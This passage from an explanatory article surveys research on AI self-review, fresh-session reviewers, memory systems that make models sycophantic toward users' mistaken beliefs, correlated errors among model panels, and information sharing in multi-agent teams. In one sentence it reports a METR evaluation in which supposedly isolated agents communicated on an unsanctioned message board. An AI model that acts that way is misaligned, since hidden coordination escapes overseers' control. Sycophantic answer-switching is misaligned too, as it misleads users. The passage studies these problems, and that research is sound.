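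The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made on their own. Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as outside material, and they caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share they could have corrected, because they may have missed the rest for lack of knowledge. If the same holds in reviews, presenting a model's work as someone else's would help it catch only a modest share of the errors it had missed.

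### Newer tests on reasoning models

Tsui found that the blind spot, which averaged 64.5% in other models, was small in models that reason at length before answering. It was sometimes negative, meaning that these models did better on errors in their own replies. After an error in its own reply, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with reasoning off, 79.3% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning on. One exception was a small Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

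A reasoning model can also recover without mentioning the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning on school math problems. R1 models gave the right final answer without correcting the error in writing in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly recovered from 42.7% of the errors on school math and 81.9% on a harder set.

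A review is supposed to produce a list of errors, so silent recovery is useless there, even though it is good enough for a user who only wants the answer. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested what makes a model name an error. They inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's private reasoning and kept only the tasks on which the agent failed to correct it unprompted. They then asked the agent to audit its reasoning. In some conditions, they also added an exact copy of the wrong step, presented as a user's message, a calculator's output or a stored memory.

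On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B identified and rejected the wrong step 16.7% of the time after the request alone and 70.0% when a copy of the step appeared as a memory. Repeating the step inside the agent's own reasoning added only 6.7 points, so repetition can't account for the gain. At least one outside label produced a significant gain in 10 of 12 combinations of models and tasks, and the best label in each of those 10 added 23 to 93 points.

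Reasoning models again had less room to improve. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B already named 76.7% of the errors after the request alone, and no label raised that share significantly. DeepSeek-R1 named every error in every condition. Qwen3-30B with reasoning on did improve, from 53.3% to 83.3%, when the copy appeared as a memory. Each result comes from about 30 tasks, or 10 to 13 for DeepSeek-R1.

These figures probably exaggerate what a fresh session can do, because the copy showed the agent which claim to examine. A fresh reviewer receives the whole paging function and no hint to check the rounding. The results also suggest an easier alternative, where the user stays in the old session and pastes the function back as outside material. The experiments on fresh-session review did not test this.

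### One review in four forms

Song compared four kinds of review on 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors (150 in total): a false fact, an internal contradiction, something unsuited to the intended setting, something a reader could misunderstand, and an important omission. In a function that counted working days, for example, the false fact was that Saturday is a working day.

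The same model then reviewed every piece, with three runs of each kind of review. A program compared the reviewer's findings with the planted errors by line number, keyword and type. The table gives the averages from the revised version of the paper.

| Review | What the reviewer read | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The finished work | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
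| Same session, one review | The full history | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with prompt | The finished work and the prompt that requested it | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | The full history and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

None of the reviewers found many of the planted errors. In a fresh session, the reviewer found an average of 1.4 of the five and reported 3.1 other problems. Those other problems counted as false positives even if they were real mistakes, so true precision may be higher.

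Review in a fresh session did 1.5 points better than a single review in the old session, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). The fresh session's lead over the reviewer that also read the original prompt was not significant either (p = 0.057). Only its lead over a second review in the old session was significant (p = 0.004). Song corrected all three p-values for multiple comparisons.

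#### Why Song withdrew the broader claim

The first version of the paper claimed that fresh-session review beat all three alternatives, and that this ranking held in every run. Song later rechecked the records and found that the fresh session had come first only in the first run, the only one that the original significance tests had used. The F1 scores for each run were:

| Review | Run 1 (%) | Run 2 (%) | Run 3 (%) |
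|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Same session, one review | 25.7 | 28.6 | 19.4 (excluded) |
| Fresh session with prompt | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
| Same session, second review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 |

Song excluded the third run of single same-session reviews because he could not confirm that a model had written them. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appear word for word in the script that created the results files. Including the run, which had the lowest score of the three, would lower the average for same-session review from 27.1% to 24.5% and make the fresh session's lead over every alternative significant. The remaining records don't contain the model's raw output either, and Song describes them as unverified.

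Even the surviving result depends heavily on the first run. The fresh session beat the second same-session review by 18.5 points in the first run and 2.5 points in the second, but fell 0.2 points behind in the third. The first run accounts for almost nine-tenths of the average gap. The significance test treats the 30 pieces of work as its sample, so it can't show whether another set of runs would give a similar result.

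The reviewers also wrote in different languages, Korean in the old sessions and English in the fresh ones. Models may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh sessions. But the scoring program compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, which would count against reviews in English. Song concludes that the direction of the bias is uncertain. Both fresh reviewers wrote in English, but the one with the original prompt scored lower than the one without it, so language can't fully explain the results.

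#### What the experiment measured

Song measured how many planted errors each reviewer found. He did not measure sycophancy, self-preference or confirmation bias, although he offers them as reasons to expect fresh sessions to do better. A reviewer could miss an error because it defended an earlier decision, its context was too long, or the error was hard to see.

The planted errors also make this a weak test of anchoring. In the paging example, the old session contains the model's reasons for rounding down. Because the experiment's errors were planted, the history probably contained no such reasons to influence the reviewer. Removing the history might help more in an experiment where the model had made and justified the mistakes itself.

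History may also help reviewers find some errors. On their first review, reviewers in the old session found 18% of the errors about the intended setting, compared with 13% for fresh reviewers. However, fresh reviewers found more of the critical errors (40% versus 32%). Song did not test either difference for significance. The original prompt alone did not help with errors about the setting, as the reviewer that read it found only 9% of them.

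Removing the production history does not give a reviewer the evidence needed to catch some errors, as Song's own paper illustrates. Song had fresh sessions review the draft. One found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the tables, and a later one found that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. But the published first version still wrongly claimed that the ranking held in every run. It also cited Tsui for a rise in the blind spot on harder tasks, from 45.2% to 79.2%, that does not appear in Tsui's paper. Catching these two mistakes required the results for each run and Tsui's paper.

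### More rounds of fresh review

If fresh sessions help a second look, repeating them might find still more errors. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested this on the same 30 pieces of work. Every review now used Korean prompts, which largely removed the language problem. One condition stopped after a single fresh review. In the other three, a fresh reviewer examined the work again after reading one of the following:

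- the work and questions that had followed from the first review
- the work, those questions and answers to them from another session, which acted as the author
- the work alone, with no information from the first review

The results combine the findings of both rounds. The table gives averages for each piece of work, which contained five planted errors.

| Review | Planted errors found | False findings | Duplicates | Reported F1 | F1 without duplicates |
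|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.376 | 0.41 |
| Two passes, questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.293 | 0.35 |
| Two passes, questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.303 | 0.37 |
| Two independent passes | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.263 | 0.35 |

Song concludes that one round is best, because a reviewer under pressure to find something new invents problems. With questions and answers, the second round found an average of 0.37 more planted errors per review but added 3.24 false findings, or about nine for each additional error found. Whether the second round is worthwhile depends on the work. F1 gives false findings considerable weight, but a team releasing medical software might willingly check nine false reports to find one more real bug.

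#### How duplicates change the scores

The last column comes from rescoring the reported averages. In the published scores, a second description of the same error lowers precision as much as a false finding does. Two independent reviewers will report some of the same errors, so their combined precision falls when they agree.

A developer would merge the duplicates. After merging, the F1 formula given earlier yields 2 × 2.64/(2.64 + 5.23 + 5), or about 0.41, for one pass and 2 × 3.10/(3.10 + 9.70 + 5), or about 0.35, for two independent passes. These are estimates, because the F1 of an average differs slightly from the average F1 of the individual reviews. One pass still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.113 to about 0.06.

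The results also depend largely on how the reviews are combined. The experiment kept every finding from both passes, including the false ones. Song also took three separate one-pass reviews and kept only the findings that at least two of them shared. This gave an F1 of 0.393, the highest in the study, compared with 0.376 for one pass. The gain is small, but it shows that additional independent reviews can help if the aggregator discards findings that only one reviewer reports.

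The scores also depended on the scoring program. One-pass fresh review scored 0.286 in the original experiment and 0.376 in this one. Song attributes the increase to a new program that handles Korean word endings better, rather than to better reviews. The 0.09 increase is larger than the gap between the best and worst reviews in the original experiment, so the absolute scores in both studies deserve little weight.

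#### More context helped the second reviewer

Two-round reviews that shared more information scored higher. Reviewers that read the questions and answers scored 0.303, compared with 0.263 for independent passes, a significant difference. This counts against a general rule that less information is better. A reviewer that knows what has already come up can avoid repeating it, and the reviewers that read the questions and answers added fewer false findings in the second round (3.24 compared with 4.47).

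Merging duplicates shrinks the advantage to about 0.37 versus 0.35. Song ran the independent condition only once, but ran the other conditions three times. The answers added very little, since reviewers that read only the questions scored almost as well.

Sharing the exchange also caused a new kind of error. In a pilot, the prompt asked reviewers to check the author's answers as well. In one case, three of the four new findings criticised those answers instead of the work. Song changed the prompt to forbid this, but the average number of false findings in the pilot fell only from 11.4 to 10.5.

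### What a new session inherits from memory

All of these comparisons assume that a new session starts without the old one's conclusions. Many assistants now have a memory system that breaks this assumption. After a conversation, the system stores short notes from it, and when the user starts a new session, it copies the notes that seem relevant into the model's context. If the user of the paging function had said that customer lists always come in whole hundreds, a reviewer in a new session might find that remark in the notes and take it as a fact about the company.

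Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured this effect with simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief. A model answered a related multiple-choice question with no context, with the full conversation, or with notes from one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep). The test had 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on moral choices. The researchers define sycophancy as the share of answers that were correct without context but switched to the option the user's belief supported. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

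| What the model read before the question | Science and medicine (%) | Moral choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| The full conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |

On moral choices, giving the model a few notes from the conversation biased it far more than giving it the whole conversation. Mem0's notes averaged 47 tokens, so a long context can't be the reason. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the way the notes are extracted, which tends to keep the user's belief and drop the assistant's objection. When the simulated user admitted the mistake before the conversation ended, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

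How the system presents the notes also affects sycophancy. In a separate comparison, the rate on moral choices was 31.2% when extracted notes appeared in the usual memory format and 20.0% when they appeared as ordinary chat. Putting the full conversation into the memory format raised the rate from 12.6% to 21.4%. Chen and colleagues found a stronger effect of presentation when they placed a false claim in a memory block. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the claim 3.3% of the time by default, but 70.0% of the time when given a one-sentence instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

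The moral results may overstate the danger for a technical review, because a user's values, unlike a mistaken belief about chemistry, can reasonably have some influence on the advice they get. The effect on science and medicine was much smaller. Notes also improved answers when the simulated user had been right, correcting 38% to 43% of the models' wrong answers on science and medicine and 72% to 87% on moral choices.

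In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a larger problem with factual questions. They tested seven memory systems with two models and counted how often a misleading memory influenced the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of the factual questions correctly with no memory, 61.7% with the full earlier dialogue, and 56.3% to 63.4% with a memory system. The smaller Qwen3-8B answered 49.1% correctly with no memory, 30.6% with the full dialogue, and 26.0% to 36.0% with a memory system.

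The full dialogue was about as harmful here as the extracted notes, unlike in Bensal and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2. The two benchmarks used different models and conversations, so they don't settle whether a complete history is safer than a summary. In both, models' accuracy on factual questions was highest, or within a fraction of a point of the highest, when they read no history.

With three of the memory systems, 61% to 62% of errors occurred even though the system had retrieved the relevant information. After a user changed a preference, DeepSeek-V4-Flash relied on the outdated one in 16.3% of cases when given the full dialogue, but in 41.4% when given notes from Mem0. Notes could similarly mislead a later reviewer by preserving a design decision that the team has since reversed.

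Both groups also tried to reduce the bias. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with summaries of about the same length that recorded what both the user and the assistant had said, and sycophancy on moral choices fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. Warning the model that memories might be mistaken reduced it only to 26.5%. Xiang and colleagues found that a similar warning helped when a memory conflicted with evidence, but made the model worse at using valid memories. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average performance by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system.

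Neither benchmark tested code review or notes that an agent wrote about its own work, but both give users a reason to check what a supposedly fresh session contains. Someone who wants an unbiased review of the paging function can turn memory off and state in the prompt that every customer must appear on a page.

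## Are isolated agents independent of one another?

Turning off memory keeps earlier conclusions out of a new session, but it doesn't make two sessions statistically independent. Isolating two reviewers ensures only that neither has read the other's verdict. They are independent if learning that one has made a mistake doesn't change the probability that the other has too.

Suppose five copies of one model review the paging function in separate sessions. All five learned from the same training data, so if that data often shows page counts rounded down, each copy may treat rounding down as normal. They usually also receive the same prompt and files. If the code contains a false comment that customer lists come in batches of fifty, each copy may conclude that counting only whole pages is enough.

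Isolation can also fail, so designers have to verify it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an evaluation in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

The errors that isolated agents still share are easiest to see in numerical estimates. Suppose the true value is 100 and isolated copies of a model give answers between 500 and 2,000, centred on 1,000. Averaging many answers gives a steadier estimate, but it is still about 1,000, ten times too high.

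Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, divide the error of each answer into three parts:

error = the model's overall bias + its typical error on this question + the scatter of this one answer

Adding copies of a model to a team reduces the random scatter in their combined answer, but not the error the copies share. One study estimated both parts from 2.51 million answers that 15 open-weight models gave to 529 estimation questions before any communication, measuring errors in powers of ten. On any one question, the scatter in two copies' answers was essentially unrelated, so isolation had worked as intended. Across questions, however, the errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.906, because the copies tended to miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

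Averaging thirty copies reduced a single agent's error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been centred on the truth for each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Making the models' answers more random changed the teams' error by about 1% at most. Three rounds of debate cut the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. Agents that revised their answers without seeing their peers' answers improved at least as much.

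### The effective number of votes

The formula that Batra and colleagues applied to three debating agents works for any number of votes. Mark each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let r be the average correlation between two agents' marks across a set of questions. The effective number of votes among n agents is then:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten agents with r = 0.5 have 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, effective votes. As the number of agents grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 no number of agents is worth more than two independent ones.

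The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same neighbourhood often give similar answers. If one vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that a correlation of r between votes raises this to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that this reading assumes the agents' errors have equal variance.

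The formula therefore measures variance, which doesn't determine how accurate a majority will be. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes this point with a group whose members sometimes all copy one answer. Consider two panels of eleven agents, in which each agent is right 70% of the time and r is 0.5:

- In the first panel, all eleven agents give one common answer half the time and answer independently the rest of the time. The majority is right 81% of the time.
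- In the second, every agent is right on 54% of the questions. On the other 46%, each has only a 35% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right 61% of the time.

Both panels have 1.8 effective votes, but voting does better than a single agent in the first panel and worse in the second. A low effective number suggests that votes are redundant, but measuring how well the panel performs requires testing it against known answers.

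### Why a unanimous vote can mislead

Suppose a function is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and each of ten reviewers judges it correctly 70% of the time in either case. If their errors were independent, ten approvals would put the odds that the function is sound at (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If the reviewers instead behave like the first panel, all ten are right 36.4% of the time and all ten are wrong 15.0% of the time. Ten approvals then mean a 71% chance that the function is sound, compared with 70% after a single approval.

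In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this overconfidence in nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer for each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. All nine models chose the same label on 319 pairs, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent judges with similar accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

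Many of these pairs were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine models still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent judges. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a user would need the correct answers to know which member was best.

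A unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that work is sound than a divided vote. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that this can happen when reviewers' errors are more correlated on faulty work than on sound work. Suppose each of ten reviewers independently approves 80% of sound functions and raises false alarms on the rest. Among faulty functions, 15% contain a bug that no copy of the model can detect, so all ten reviewers approve. For the other faulty functions, each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of approving. All ten approve 10.7% of sound functions and 15% of faulty ones, so a unanimous approval makes a fault slightly more likely. Exactly eight approve for 30% of sound functions and almost never for faulty ones.

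Designers can respond by changing how many approvals they require. Li and Hai set their committees' approval thresholds using the measured error rates and the relative severity of wrong approvals and wrong rejections. This reduced losses by 15.7% compared with majority voting on questions held back for testing. Most of the gain came from accounting for severity, and less than a fifth came from modelling the correlations.

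### How correlated are different models?

Using several models reduces shared errors, but recent measurements show that a lot of correlation remains. Besides Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimates and Kohli's sentence pairs, three studies report comparable figures. Li and Hai had 28 models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject claims, math solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), each model checked the same answers for correctness ten times. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The table shows the correlation between errors in each task.

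| Task | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating quantities | 0.906 | 0.591 |
| Approving or rejecting items | 0.84 | About 0.58 to 0.60 across families |
| Judging answers repeatedly | 0.50 to 0.93 | Not reported |
| Labelling sentence pairs | Not reported | 0.44 within a family, 0.39 across families |
| Forecasting events | Not reported | 0.74 to 0.82 |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Li and Hai's figures are correlations between the hidden scores that their model gives each agent for every item. Such correlations are usually higher than those between the votes themselves, so they shouldn't be used in the formula for effective votes. The forecasting figure is high partly because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong at once. Even so, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a usual correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

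Because repeated judgments by one model were correlated, ten votes were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) similarly found that panels of 16 votes predicting the results of product tests were worth 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

Copies of one model aren't always so redundant. Voting helped a great deal in the original self-consistency experiments, where wrong answers to math problems could differ from one another and so split the vote. Li and Hai's models chose between two verdicts and usually repeated the same one, so taking the majority of three samples barely helped.

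#### Different companies, similar mistakes

Using models from different developers does not reliably make agents independent. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate model from each family lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94, while changing the prompt's wording or the randomness of the answers had almost no effect.

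Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

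Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Using better models on a panel may therefore make each vote more accurate but also more redundant. Both leaderboards predate the current leading models, so their data can't show how far this trend has continued.

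Models often find the same questions difficult and give the same wrong answers to them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Some apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the test's answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question on which all four models tested gave the same answer, but the key had a different one. Such mistakes can inflate the measured correlation, but probably don't account for most of it. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key, and removing them changed the average shared error by only 5.3%.

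### Many reports from one source

Agents can also share errors because they relied on the same evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network creates many false identities. An "epistemic Sybil" is a report that looks like further support for a conclusion but adds no information to the reports already received. A program can create one without any deceit by asking two agents to summarise the same document.

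Suppose a function has a 50% chance of being faulty, and an agent whose reports are right 70% of the time reports a fault. A second agent with the same accuracy also reports a fault. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of a fault stays at 70%. If the two reports are independent, the probability rises to 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%. The texts may be identical in both cases, so no rule based only on the reports can always give the right probability.

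A second report from the same source can still be useful, because the second reader may catch something the first missed. Bara models each report as the true value plus an error in the source and an error in reading it. Adding readers reduces the reading error but not the source error. If the reading errors are independent, r in the effective-votes formula is the source error's share of the total variance.

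Bara first checked the mathematics in a simulation where the two kinds of error were equally large, which gives r = 0.5. One aggregator treated every report as independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. The range contained it 94.9% of the time with one report, but only 38.1% of the time with 32 reports from the same source. Coverage stayed near 95% for an aggregator that accounted for the shared source.

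#### Agents reading the same memo

Bara then replaced the simulated reports with reports from a small language model. The model read short memos about the revenue of invented companies, so it could not recall the answers from training. Each memo gave one business segment's revenue directly, another's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth since the previous quarter. The model had to calculate the total.

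Across 300 companies, the aggregator that treated reports as independent gave ranges that contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. With 16 reports, the ranges contained the true value 40.0% of the time when all the reports came from one memo and 92.7% of the time when each came from a different memo. The drop therefore came from counting one memo many times, not from the number of reports.

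Copies of the model also tended to misread a memo in the same way. Their reading errors had a correlation of 0.719, so averaging 32 reports removed much less error than it would have with independent errors. An aggregator that corrected only for the shared memo gave ranges that were too narrow, containing the true value as little as 85.0% of the time. When Bara also corrected for the shared misreading, the ranges contained the true value 94.0% to 95.3% of the time. He added this second correction after seeing that the first was not enough, but he estimated the correlation from separate companies.

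#### Similar wording and common origin

One possible defence is to merge reports that look alike. Bara tested this on 200 companies, with four reports on each, drawn from either one memo or four. He replaced the agents' explanations with prepared text, worded either similarly or differently, and a program grouped the reports by similarity. Changing the wording altered the number of groups by an average of 1.425, while changing the number of memos from one to four altered it by 0.040, which was not statistically significant.

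The program therefore merged separate evidence worded alike and kept duplicates worded differently. The test was deliberately harsh because the prepared explanations contained no clues about which memo an agent had read, whereas real explanations might quote a figure that reveals their source. All of Bara's agent experiments also used one small model and one kind of artificial document. The experiments still show why an aggregator benefits from a record of what each agent read, although different sources can contain the same error.

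### When isolated sessions remember the same answer

Agents can also draw on a common source outside their contexts if the model memorised it in training. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song) uses isolated sessions to look for such memories. Separate attempts should produce somewhat different code if the model solves the problem by reasoning, and the same code if it has memorised a solution.

Song chose nine problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs whose accepted fixes could have appeared in training data. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each problem in five isolated sessions, for 45 attempts in total. To measure how much the solutions varied, Song gave the model only the bug description, not the project's code. Song set the model's randomness to zero, although small differences in how the hardware processes requests can still change the output.

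On two problems, all five sessions produced the same patch, character for character. One patch matched the accepted fix exactly, and the other came close. The model answered within six seconds and wrote no analysis first. In separate runs with the project's code, its patches for both problems passed the tests in all five attempts. On six other problems, the sessions began with an analysis of the bug and produced four or five different approaches.

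Recall plausibly explains the two identical sets of patches, especially since the model hadn't seen the code it was changing. But the patches could also match because both fixes were short, and a simple bug may have one obvious solution. Song also reports that a contamination score perfectly separated recalled solutions from reasoned ones, but assigned problems to those two groups partly by the behaviour the score measures. The study can't show how common such identical patches are, because it used one model and nine hand-picked problems, only three of which were classed as recalled.

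The third of those problems gives the clearest reason to distrust a vote, because the five sessions produced almost identical patches that differed substantially from the accepted fix. Song suggests that the model had memorised another solution, perhaps from an online discussion, but did not find the source. In five separate runs with the project's code, none of the model's patches could be applied to the files.

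## When does sharing information beat isolation?

In most of the debates described so far, every agent had the same question and the same evidence, so peers could offer new arguments but few new facts. Isolation does more harm when each agent knows something the others don't. If the facts needed to answer a question are spread over several agents, a vote among isolated agents can get the answer wrong no matter how many vote.

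### A choice that no agent can make alone

Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Each group member receives shared facts that favour a wrong option, and private facts that favour the right option once the group combines them. Members do not know which of their facts are private.

Suppose three agents must choose a programmer to maintain the paging function, and each strength they know of counts as one point. Each agent knows the shared strengths, plus one strength of Ana's that the other two don't know.

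| Candidate | Shared strengths | Private strengths | Total that each agent sees | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 (one per agent) | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cleo | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Working alone, all three agents choose Ben. If they then share only their conclusions, each sees that the other two agree and has no reason to reconsider. If one agent shares its private fact about Ana, the other two see a tie, with three strengths each for Ana and Ben. All three agents prefer Ana only after each has shared its private fact about her.

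People often fail to pool their private information too. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on communication among agents in hidden-profile tasks, cites a 2012 meta-analysis of studies of human groups. Those groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones, and they found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

### Agents that keep their facts to themselves

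*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents choose among three refuges. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another is the only one who knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out West City. The remaining two agents know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire is blocking the truck, which rules out East Town. North Hill is the right choice because a driveway still leads there.

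The study ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta ten times on each task. Before discussion, the models' accuracy ranged from 8.2% to 21.7%, worse than guessing among three options. After discussion, it averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts, while GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Sharing therefore beat isolation for most models, but it usually achieved only a small part of the improvement possible with all the facts.

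Scores before discussion are low partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept the 57 on which its agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when each had only its own. The benchmark shows how agents handle such tasks, but not how often real work resembles them.

People also did three of the tasks. Talking raised the scores of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5% and those of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8% to 23.3%. When given all the facts, people scored 60.4% and GPT-4.1 agents scored 73.3%. The agents were better than people at using a full set of facts but worse at putting one together by talking.

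In a further experiment on 18 tasks, the program made every agent disclose all its facts in its first message, and accuracy rose to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The agents could use the facts once they had read them, so the main problem was that they didn't bring them up. Telling agents in the prompt to share everything they knew was less effective, and GPT-4.1 reached only 46.7% that way on the three tasks above.

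Li and colleagues also tried a short protocol that doesn't require full disclosure. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. GPT-4.1 scored 80.0% with this protocol and Gemini-2.5-Flash 72.7%. In the evacuation task, an agent could mention at most four of its eight facts. If agents picked facts at random, all four private ones would be shared only about 6% of the time, so the protocol probably helped agents choose what to mention.

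The size of the improvement is uncertain because the baselines look too low. Without the protocol, GPT-4.1 scored 3.7% on these 18 tasks but 32.1% on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 17.3% here and 55.0% on the full benchmark. If the higher scores are used as baselines, the protocol added about 48 points for GPT-4.1 and 18 for Gemini, rather than 76 and 55.

#### Cooperation and contradiction

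An agent that agrees too readily may never mention the fact that would change the group's answer, but one that always objects can prevent any decision. On the three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 20.0% to 24.2% with cooperative prompts. With a very conflictual prompt, 25.8% of agents ended with the right answer, but no group reached a majority for it. With a milder conflictual prompt, they scored 1.7%, so the effect of conflict did not increase steadily with its strength.

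The best mixture depended on the model. Telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to dissent raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, and adding more dissenters reduced the gain. The same change cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Unlike the diagnosis study with a devil's advocate, this experiment measures the dissenter's effect, because it included teams without one. But it used too few tasks to give much guidance about which models would benefit elsewhere.

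Larger groups generally gained less from discussion, with improvements falling from 34.8 points for three agents to 0.6 points for seven, although groups of six gained more than groups of five. Each group size had its own tasks, and every size except groups of four had only five to seven. Some of the decline may reflect harder tasks rather than more agents.

### Teams of agents on ordinary work

Hidden-profile tasks make sharing necessary by design. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, looked instead at practical jobs, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

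- Independent: workers never read one another's output, and an aggregator joins their results without comparing or counting them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator, or lead agent, divides the task, reads the workers' results and can start another round.
- Decentralised: all the agents read one another's messages over several rounds and try to reach consensus.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages directly.

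The current version of the study covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The researchers gave single agents and teams the same total budget, so each team member had a smaller share. The table shows average success rates, some of which were calculated from rounded percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent (%) | Independent (%) | Centralised (%) |
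|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |
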